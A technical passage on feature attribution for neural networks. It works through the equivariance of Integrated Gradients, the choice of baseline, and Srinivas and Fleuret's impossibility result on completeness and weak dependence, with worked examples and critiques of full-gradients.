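A general rotation $R$ mixes the features instead of rearranging them. Its transpose is still its inverse, so the gradient is still equivariant, and with a zero baseline the line rotates correctly. But the last step, the elementwise product, fails because $Ra \odot Rb$ is usually not $R(a \odot b)$.

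For example, $f = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has the same value at all points equally far from zero, and IG with a zero baseline gives the attribution $(x_1^2, x_2^2)$. At the input $(1,0)$, the attribution is also $(1,0)$. Rotating the input by 45 degrees moves it to about $(0.71, 0.71)$, where IG gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Rotating the first attribution by the same angle would instead give about $(0.71, 0.71)$, which adds up to about 1.41, although the output is 1 at both inputs.

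No other complete method could satisfy rotation equivariance in general either. Rotating $(x_1, x_2)$ by 180 degrees changes the sign of both features, so equivariance would change the sign of both attributions and of their total. But $f(-x) = f(x)$, so with a zero baseline completeness keeps the total the same. Equivariance and completeness can therefore both hold only if $f(x) = f(0)$. Reversing the signs is also a change of units with a factor of $-1$, so by affine scale invariance IG's attributions stay the same.

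Rotating a photograph is different from rotating its vector of pixel values. A quarter turn of a square photograph only rearranges the pixels, so it is a permutation and the guarantee applies. A 45-degree turn is not a permutation, because it requires blending neighbouring pixels. Crabbé and van der Schaar use only quarter turns and reflections in their experiments, although the networks they test were also designed for 45-degree turns.

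The problem is harder to avoid for a three-dimensional object stored as a cloud of points, because rotating the object mixes each point's three coordinates. One remedy is to add up IG's attributions for the three coordinates of each point. The sum is the dot product of the point's displacement from the baseline and its average gradient. Rotations preserve dot products, so the sum stays the same if the baseline puts every point at the centre of the rotation.

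### Which baselines a symmetry leaves unchanged

Crabbé and van der Schaar make the condition on the baseline their first guideline, which recommends a baseline that every symmetry of the model leaves unchanged. For a model whose symmetries include all translations of an image with wrap-around, the baseline must be a uniform image, whether black, white or grey. In their experiments they use zero, which every matrix maps to itself.

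Different baselines satisfy the guideline and the shift test. Zero satisfies the guideline for every group of matrices but doesn't follow any shift. The mean of each feature follows every shift, but a symmetry may change it. For example, if photographs in a dataset tend to be brighter at the top, turning the mean image upside down changes it. For any finite group of matrices, averaging a baseline over the group gives one that every symmetry in the group leaves unchanged. For the swap, the baseline $(1,0)$ and its swapped version $(0,1)$ average to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and IG for $h$ then gives $(1.5, 0.5)$ at $(2,1)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$ at $(1,2)$.

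Crabbé and van der Schaar also remark that the equivariance of IG implies that of expected gradients, which averages IG over baselines from the training data. This requires the distribution of baselines to have the symmetry too, because rearranging the input is equivalent to rearranging all the baselines in the opposite direction, which would otherwise change the average. A dataset that contains every image together with its mirror image would satisfy this condition for reflections.

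Attributions can remain equivariant when the baseline changes, provided that it changes along with the input. For example, if the baseline is a suitably blurred copy of a photograph, it moves when the photograph moves, and so does IG's heatmap. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) states that its attributions are equivariant under quarter turns and reflections if the user transforms both the input and the baseline. IG's guarantee is broader because it covers every permutation. The spectral method's path comes from a matrix decomposition of the difference between input and baseline, and an arbitrary shuffle of the pixels would usually change both the decomposition and the path.

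Constant shifts lie outside this framework. A matrix maps zero to zero, but adding a non-zero $m$ moves zero to $m$. It moves every other point too, since $x + m$ never equals $x$. The guideline therefore can't be satisfied for $h$ and the shift $(1,-1)$, even though the shift is a symmetry of the model. The finiteness requirement also fails, because repeating the shift never returns an input to its starting point. Crabbé and van der Schaar cite the 2017 shift test as a predecessor, although that test concerns re-encodings, not symmetries.

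Re-encoding the inputs can turn a symmetry that the framework covers into one that it doesn't. The model $x_1 x_2$ has the swap as a symmetry. If somebody adds 1 to the first feature of every input, the adjusted model is $(z_1 - 1)z_2$, and its corresponding symmetry takes $(z_1, z_2)$ to $(z_2 + 1,\ z_1 - 1)$. No matrix can represent this map, because it moves zero to $(1,-1)$. The map leaves $(1,0)$ unchanged, which is where the re-encoding sends the old zero. So a user who keeps the baseline at zero after the re-encoding also loses the guarantee of equivariance.

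### Equal credit for interchangeable features

The 2017 axiom of symmetry-preservation is a special case of permutation equivariance. Let $P$ swap features $i$ and $k$, and suppose that the swap doesn't change the model. If the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, then $Px = x$ and $Px' = x'$. Equivariance gives

$$A(x, x', f) = A(Px, Px', f) = P\,A(x, x', f),$$

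so the attributions of $i$ and $k$ are equal. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the axiom by the fact that both features play exactly the same role, and the equation makes this precise.

A method can preserve symmetry without being equivariant. Suppose it uses the straight line when the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, and otherwise raises $x_1$ before $x_2$. This method preserves symmetry, but for $x_1 x_2$ with a zero baseline it gives $(0,2)$ at both $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, whereas equivariance would require $(2,0)$ at $(1,2)$. Equivariance still doesn't single out IG, because the earlier bent path applies the same formula to every feature and so is also equivariant.

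The swap must leave unchanged everything that the method uses. *Causal Integrated Gradients* also uses a graph of causes and effects among the features, so it can guarantee equal attributions only if the two features also have the same causes and effects and the mechanisms that connect them are interchangeable.

Equal attributions create a practical problem when a user sees only the highest-ranked features. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that predict from a molecule's structure whether it causes mutations. In 25 molecules, a symmetry exchanges two nitro groups, and IG gave both groups equal attributions. But for 6 of the 25, the list of the ten highest-ranked connections between atoms included only one of the groups. The order in which the computer stored the connections determined which group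 it was. In all six cases, the model's output was the same, up to rounding error, whichever group the list included.

Xu and colleagues prove that this conflict can be unavoidable. If every smallest adequate explanation changes under some symmetry of the molecule, no rule can return a single explanation that is as small as possible and also respects the symmetry. They recommend showing all interchangeable connections together, which added an average of 0.43 connections per molecule. Six cases out of 25 is a small sample, and their confidence interval runs from 12% to 43%. But they found a non-trivial symmetry in 93.4% of the 4,337 molecules in a standard dataset.

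### Experiments on exact and approximate symmetries

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested models that are invariant by design. They shifted heartbeats and pictures of clothing, and reordered the atoms in molecules, the points in point clouds and the words in film reviews. Each test covered between 433 and 1,000 examples. Molecules and point clouds have too many possible orderings to try them all, so the researchers sampled 50 per example.

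Gradient Shap, which estimates an average of gradients from random samples, consistently failed to be equivariant. So did Feature Permutation, which replaces a feature with its value in another example. In five pictures of clothing chosen to illustrate the problem, the similarity between Gradient Shap's heatmap and the correctly moved one was between 0.06 and 0.21.

They blame the random baselines. However, their appendix reports a zero baseline wherever a method needs one, so the randomness in Gradient Shap may have come from the points sampled between the baseline and the input. Random sampling can also lower the score of a method that has no symmetry problem, since two runs on the same unmoved picture would differ. Comparing repeated runs on the same picture would show how much of the failure sampling explains.

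They also tested image classifiers that are only approximately invariant under quarter turns and reflections, and IG again fell short of full equivariance, which is a score of 1. On 96-by-96-pixel CINIC-10 images, the average equivariance scores were 0.87 for IG, 0.85 for DeepLIFT and 0.81 for Gradient Shap. One of the eight transformations in this group leaves the image unchanged, so IG automatically scores 1 on it, and its average over the other seven is about 0.85.

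During training, the outputs of one such classifier stayed almost invariant while its gradients lost their equivariance. The same happened to networks that had no built-in translation invariance but learned it from randomly translated examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn that a method's good score on an exactly invariant model doesn't carry over to an approximately invariant one.

A small, steep ripple, like the one added to a model earlier, shows how this can happen. Take

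$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\,\sin(100x_1)\cos(100x_2).$$

Swapping the features changes the output by at most 0.01, but at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives roughly $(1.5, 0.5)$ instead of $(1,1)$. The cosine between this attribution and its swapped version is only 0.6. BShap's attributions change by less than 0.02, so in this example near-symmetric outputs lead to near-symmetric attributions for BShap but not for IG.

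Testing attributions with small input perturbations would not reliably catch such failures. On heartbeat data, Crabbé and van der Schaar measured the correlation between an explanation's equivariance and its largest change under tiny perturbations. It ranged from $-0.62$ for IG to $-0.23$ for ablation, too weak for one test to replace the other.

One response is to average the explanation over the symmetries, which Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend for explanations that ought to be invariant. Doing this directly to an attribution would turn $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ into $(1.5, 1.5)$ and erase the difference between the features. For permutations, the average has to undo each rearrangement first:

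$$\bar{A}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \rho[g]^{-1}A(\rho[g]x).$$

This is equivariant by construction, and it keeps completeness because rearranging attributions doesn't change their sum. *DAVE* (2026) applies a similar filter to vision transformers, a type of image network. It keeps the part of the attribution that moves consistently with small spatial changes in the image and suppresses the rest.

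Filtering is appropriate if the inconsistency comes from the method. In the ripple example it comes from the model, whose slopes are asymmetric. Averaging would give $(1,1)$ and hide that asymmetry. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) argues that the model itself may rely on different evidence after a transformation, and that correcting the explanation afterwards can't change this. It therefore uses attribution equivariance as a training signal, to teach the network to rely on corresponding parts of the picture before and after the transformation.

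## Completeness against constant attributions where the model is linear

Some changes to an input alter the model's output but not its slopes, whereas a symmetry leaves the output unchanged. In the two-pixel model $2x_1 + 3x_2$, the slopes are 2 and 3 everywhere, so no change to the input can affect them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) argued in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that no attribution method can satisfy both completeness and the requirement that the attribution stay the same when the input changes but the slopes don't.

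### Weak dependence

A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is $w \cdot x + b$ for fixed weights $w$ and intercept $b$. The one-ReLU network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has two regions, with $w = 1$ and $b = 0$ below 1, and $w = 0$ and $b = 1$ above 1.

An attribution has weak dependence on the input if, within each region, it depends only on that region's $w$ and $b$, and so is the same at every point. Srinivas and Fleuret start from the common practice of explaining a linear model by showing its weights, which are the same for every input. Weak dependence extends this practice to each linear piece of a network.

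The gradient has weak dependence because it equals $w$ throughout the region. Srinivas and Fleuret also list guided back-propagation as having weak dependence, which is only partly right. Guided back-propagation stays constant as long as the same ReLUs are on, but it can depend on more than $w$ and $b$. At $x = \tfrac12$, it gives 0 for the one-ReLU network and 1 for the equivalent three-ReLU network, although both have $w = 1$ and $b = 0$ there.

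Weak dependence conflicts with ordinary completeness. If two inputs $x$ and $y$ in the same region have different outputs, then with a fixed baseline $x'$ their attributions must add up to different totals, $f(x) - f(x')$ and $f(y) - f(x')$, so the attributions can't be the same. In the two-pixel model with a black baseline, the total is 5 at $(1,1)$ and 2 at $(1,0)$. This rules out weak dependence for IG, BShap and every other complete method.

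### A wider meaning of completeness

Srinivas and Fleuret wanted a result that didn't depend on addition. They call an attribution complete if a function $\phi$ can recover the output from the attribution and the input:

$$\phi\big(A(x, f),\ x\big) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } f \text{ and } x.$$

In the version with a baseline, $\phi$ also takes the baseline $x'$ and its attribution as inputs, and must return $f(x) - f(x')$. Ordinary completeness is the special case in which $\phi$ sums the attributions.

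The wider definition includes some methods whose attributions don't add up to the required total. The gradient is complete under this definition on linear models without an intercept, because $\phi$ can multiply each slope by the feature's value and add the products. For two white pixels, this gives $2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 1 = 5$. The gradient also has weak dependence, so the short argument about two inputs no longer proves a conflict.

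A NeurIPS reviewer of *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) found its definition of completeness too loose, because a $\phi$ that ignores the attribution and returns $f(x)$ makes every attribution complete. Srinivas and Fleuret added the condition that $\phi$ must vary with the attribution, but this isn't enough. A $\phi$ designed for one model could still return $f(x)$ for the right attribution and some other number for any other. Requiring the same $\phi$ for all models prevents this, and their proof relies on that requirement.

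*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. It uses "complete" in yet another sense, to mean that the ranking orders every pair of features. The theorem doesn't require attributions to have a particular sum, whereas completeness in Sarpong and Commey's survey and in the 2017 axioms does.

### Counting parameters

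Srinivas and Fleuret's impossibility result relies on counting. With $n$ features, a linear piece has $n$ weights and one intercept, which makes $n + 1$ parameters, but an attribution has only $n$ entries. They conclude that two different pieces, $(w, b)$ and $(\tilde w, \tilde b)$, must share an attribution. Since $\phi$ then receives the same attribution and the same input for both, it must return the same output:

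$$w \cdot x + b = \tilde w \cdot x + \tilde b.$$

This must hold throughout the region, so $\tilde w = w$ and $\tilde b = b$, which contradicts the assumption that the two pieces differ.

The step from counting to a shared attribution has a gap, because one real number can encode two. Suppose a model with one feature has $w = 2.5$ and $b = 7.1$. Alternating their digits gives 27.51, from which we can recover both numbers and compute the output at any $x$. One more digit can record the signs. With more features, the first entry can encode both $w_1$ and $b$, while the others hold the remaining weights. This attribution has weak dependence and is complete in the wider sense, so the proposition is false as stated.

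Such an attribution has no practical use, because its first entry doesn't measure a contribution and can change sharply when the model barely changes. With $b = 0$, raising $w$ from 1.99 to 2 changes the code from 10.909 to 20.

The proof works if the attribution must change continuously with $w$ and $b$, an assumption that Srinivas and Fleuret don't state. With one feature, each pair $(w, b)$ is a point in a plane, and the attribution assigns a number to it. Any two points with different numbers can be connected by two routes that meet only at the ends. The number passes through every value in between along each route, so some point on one route has the same number as a different point on the other. With $n$ features, a theorem of topology, invariance of domain, implies that $n + 1$ numbers can't be continuously encoded in $n$ without such collisions.

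The same problem arose in research on neural networks that take sets as input. These networks turn each member of a set into a vector and add the vectors, and earlier work had conjectured that the vectors would not need more entries for larger sets. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, showed that the analysis supporting this conjecture needed highly discontinuous functions. With continuous functions, the vector needs at least as many entries as the largest set has members. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) adds that a discontinuous encoding can produce numbers so large that real hardware can't tell some sets apart. Alternating digits has a similar practical limit because a computer stores only a fixed number of digits.

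Srinivas and Fleuret list exceptions to the version of the proposition with a baseline. If the input and the baseline lie in the same linear piece, the intercept cancels and $w \cdot (x - x')$ recovers the difference in output. ReLU networks without biases are another exception. Their intercepts are all zero, so the output at any point is the gradient there times the input, and $w \cdot x - \tilde w \cdot x'$ recovers the difference, where $\tilde w$ is the gradient at the baseline. Trained networks usually have biases, and a baseline such as a black image is unlikely to share a linear piece with a photograph.

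### Three rankings on one linear piece

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function of two features:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if both features are at most } 1, \\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if both are above } 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They compute IG with a zero baseline at three points in the upper piece. Along the line to $(t,t)$, the model has slopes $(1,3)$ up to $(1,1)$ and $(3,1)$ afterwards, so IG gives $\big(1 + 3(t-1),\ 3 + (t-1)\big)$.

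| Input | Output | Gradient | IG, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.5, 1.5)$ | 6 | $(3,1)$ | $(2.5, 3.5)$ |
| $(2,2)$ | 8 | $(3,1)$ | $(4,4)$ |
| $(4,4)$ | 16 | $(3,1)$ | $(10,6)$ |

The second feature gets the larger attribution at the first point, the two features get equal attributions at the second, and the first feature gets the larger attribution at the third. Yet at all three points the output is three times as sensitive to the first feature as to the second, so Srinivas and Fleuret call the attributions at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(2,2)$ counterintuitive.

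A reviewer objected that the function isn't continuous, whereas a ReLU network is. The jumps do matter at other inputs. On the way to $(2,3)$, the line passes through the part where the output is 0, and IG's attributions add up to about 8.17 instead of 9. But the example is easy to repair. The function

$$h(x) = x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + 3x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

is continuous, agrees with $f$ on both linear pieces, and has the same IG attributions at the three points.

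The repaired version also shows that the changing ranking doesn't come from IG's use of a straight path. Because $h$ is a sum of one function per feature, BShap and every path method give the same attributions, equal to how much each feature added to the output. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1.5 adds 2.5 to the output whatever $x_2$ is, and raising $x_2$ by the same amount adds 3.5.

So the attributions are correct as a division of the output. Gradient times input gives $(4.5, 1.5)$ at the first point, which also adds up to 6 and agrees with the slopes, but it credits the first feature with 4.5 when that feature added only 2.5. For someone deciding which feature to change next, however, $(3,1)$ is the useful answer. IG's ranking would mislead them because, as with the two investments, the option that has contributed more is not the one that would add more next.

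Moving the baseline to $(1,1)$ removes the disagreement about ranking, because the whole line then lies in the upper piece. IG gives $(1.5, 0.5)$, $(3,1)$ and $(9,3)$, always in the ratio of the slopes. The attributions still grow with the input, so weak dependence still fails.

### Is weak dependence desirable?

One NeurIPS reviewer was not convinced that attributions should satisfy weak dependence, because they can then change abruptly when the input crosses from one linear piece to the next. For $h$, the gradient jumps from $(1,3)$ to $(3,1)$ as the input moves from $(0.99, 0.99)$ to $(1.01, 1.01)$. For the same move, IG changes only from $(0.99, 2.97)$ to $(1.03, 3.01)$.

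Taimeskhanov and Garreau list a property called robustness, which requires an attribution to change continuously with the input. An attribution that is constant on every piece and doesn't jump at the borders must be constant everywhere, so only methods that give a network the same attribution at every input can satisfy both weak dependence and robustness. The gradient satisfies weak dependence but isn't robust, while IG violates weak dependence and changes smoothly on $h$.

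The stability that weak dependence provides also depends on the size of the model's linear pieces. A linear model has only one piece, so every input gets the same attribution. A deep network can have a very large number of pieces, and two similar photographs may lie in different ones and get different attributions.

### Full-gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that the conflict arises because attributions score only the input features and so have no place for the intercept. Their alternative, full-gradients, also scores the network's biases. It is meant to capture the importance of groups of pixels too. A bicycle is still recognisable with any one pixel missing, but may not be with a wheel missing, and a neuron can respond to the wheel as a whole.

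Write $\beta$ for the list of all biases in a ReLU network. If someone multiplies the input and every bias by the same positive number $k$, each neuron's value is also multiplied by $k$, and so is the output:

$$f(kx;\ k\beta) = k\,f(x;\ \beta).$$

Differentiating with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives an exact decomposition:

$$f(x;\ \beta) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_\beta f \cdot \beta.$$

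The full-gradient consists of the slopes $\nabla_x f$ and, for each bias, that bias times the output's slope with respect to it. Both parts are constant as long as the same ReLUs are on. Together with the input, they recover the output exactly, so full-gradients are complete in the wider sense. Their entries don't add up to the output, because the slopes must still be multiplied by $x$. Multiplying them in advance would give the right sum but lose weak dependence.

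For the one-ReLU network at $x = 2$, the outer bias gets an attribution of 1, and the inner bias and the input get 0. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer attributing output to biases over choosing a baseline. But the input gets no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1, so its attribution violates Sensitivity(a), as the gradient does.

The bias terms add up to the intercept $b$, which depends only on the function, but how they divide it depends on the implementation. At $x = \tfrac12$ the two biases of the one-ReLU network get 1 and $-1$, while the only bias in the three-ReLU network gets 0. Both sums are 0, but a user would see two nonzero terms for the first network and none for the second. This example confirms a reviewer's assumption that the method lacks implementation invariance. Reporting the gradient and the total intercept would avoid the problem and require only $n + 1$ numbers.

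Earlier work had already treated biases as inputs. Another reviewer pointed to work on LRP and gradient times input, including an example from the DeepLIFT paper that uses the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. When the input is just above 10, it gets an attribution slightly above 10 and the bias gets $-10$. The output is close to zero just below and just above 10, but these two large terms appear as soon as the input crosses 10.

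For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the terms into a single heatmap, which they call FullGrad. They acknowledge that this brings back the conflict, because a heatmap has one number per pixel. When they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest in ImageNet photographs, the network's output changed less with FullGrad than with the four other methods they tested. FullGrad did less well at finding which pixels to remove to turn an 8 into a 3, because it discards the signs. A version that kept the signs did much better on that task but worse on the other tests.

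### Full-gradients after a shift

The two-pixel example shows what happens to full-gradients when somebody subtracts 1 from every pixel and adjusts the model.

| | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Model | $2x_1 + 3x_2$ | $2z_1 + 3z_2 + 5$ |
| The two white pixels | $(1,1)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Gradient | $(2,3)$ | $(2,3)$ |
| Contribution of the pixels | 5 | 0 |
| Contribution of the bias | 0 | 5 |
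| Output | 5 | 5 |

The decomposition is exact both times, but the whole output is attributed to the pixels the first time and to the bias the second, because the intercept is the value that the linear piece would have at an input of all zeros. Full-gradients don't require the user to choose a baseline, but they still use the encoding's zero as their baseline.

Adding more numbers to the attribution can't solve this. Let $R(x, f)$ be a list of any length that is constant within each linear region and passes the shift test, and suppose that $\phi$ recovers every output from the list and the input. Any two inputs $x$ and $y$ in the same region of $f$ have the same list $R$. Shifting all inputs by $m = y - x$ moves $x$ to $y$. The adjusted model returns $f(x)$ there, and the list is still $R$, so $\phi(R, y)$ must equal $f(x)$. But in the original encoding, $\phi(R, y)$ must equal $f(y)$. The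 output must therefore be constant throughout the region.

A baseline that shifts with the input removes this obstacle too. Record the gradient $w$ and one extra number,

$$c = w \cdot x' + b - f(x'),$$

which is the difference at the baseline between the input's linear piece, extended that far, and the actual model. Then

$$f(x) - f(x') = w \cdot (x - x') + c.$$

$w$ and $c$ stay constant when the input moves within its region, and they pass the shift test because they don't change when the input and baseline shift together. For the two-pixel model, $c$ is 0 in both encodings if the baseline is black. Together, $w$ and $c$ recover the change in output, but they aren't an attribution in the usual sense because $c$ belongs to no feature.

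### Input invariance is not a stronger form of weak dependence

A method can satisfy input invariance without satisfying weak dependence, although Srinivas and Fleuret describe input invariance as a stronger form of weak dependence. Weak dependence requires attributions to be constant on each linear piece. IG with a re-encoded baseline passes the shift test for input invariance for every shift because of affine scale invariance, but its attributions on the upper piece of $h$ range from $(2.5, 3.5)$ to $(10, 6)$.

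PatternAttribution's attributions also vary with the input, even though the two-pixel model is linear everywhere. With independent pixels of equal variance, they are about $(1.54, 3.46)$ for the white pair and about $(0.62, 1.38)$ for the input $(1,0)$.

The reverse implication also fails. A rule that divides the intercept equally among the features has weak dependence, but it gives the two white pixels $(0,0)$ in the original encoding and $(2.5, 2.5)$ in the shifted one.

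Srinivas and Fleuret may have had in mind the broader wording of input invariance, which requires a method to mirror the model's sensitivity. If sensitivity means the model's slopes, it doesn't change when an input moves within a linear region, so the attribution shouldn't change either. But the shift test of Kindermans and colleagues doesn't compare one model's attributions for different inputs.

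A linear model $f(z) = w \cdot z + b$ shows how completeness and input invariance differ for attribution methods that use only the input and the function. Shifting every input by $-x$ moves the input $x$ to zero and turns the model into $w \cdot z + f(x)$. An input-invariant attribution must be the same before and after the shift, so it can depend only on the weights and the output $f(x)$.

| Requirement on a linear model | What the attribution can depend on | Example |
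|---|---|---|
| Input invariance | $w$ and the output $f(x)$ | Output divided equally |
| Weak dependence | $w$ and the intercept $b$ | Intercept divided equally |
| Both | $w$ | Gradient |

If the weights aren't all zero, changing the input can give the output any value while the weights and intercept stay fixed. An attribution that meets both requirements therefore can't depend on the output or the intercept. In the two-pixel model, it must be the same for an input of two black pixels as for an input of two white pixels, although their outputs are 0 and 5.
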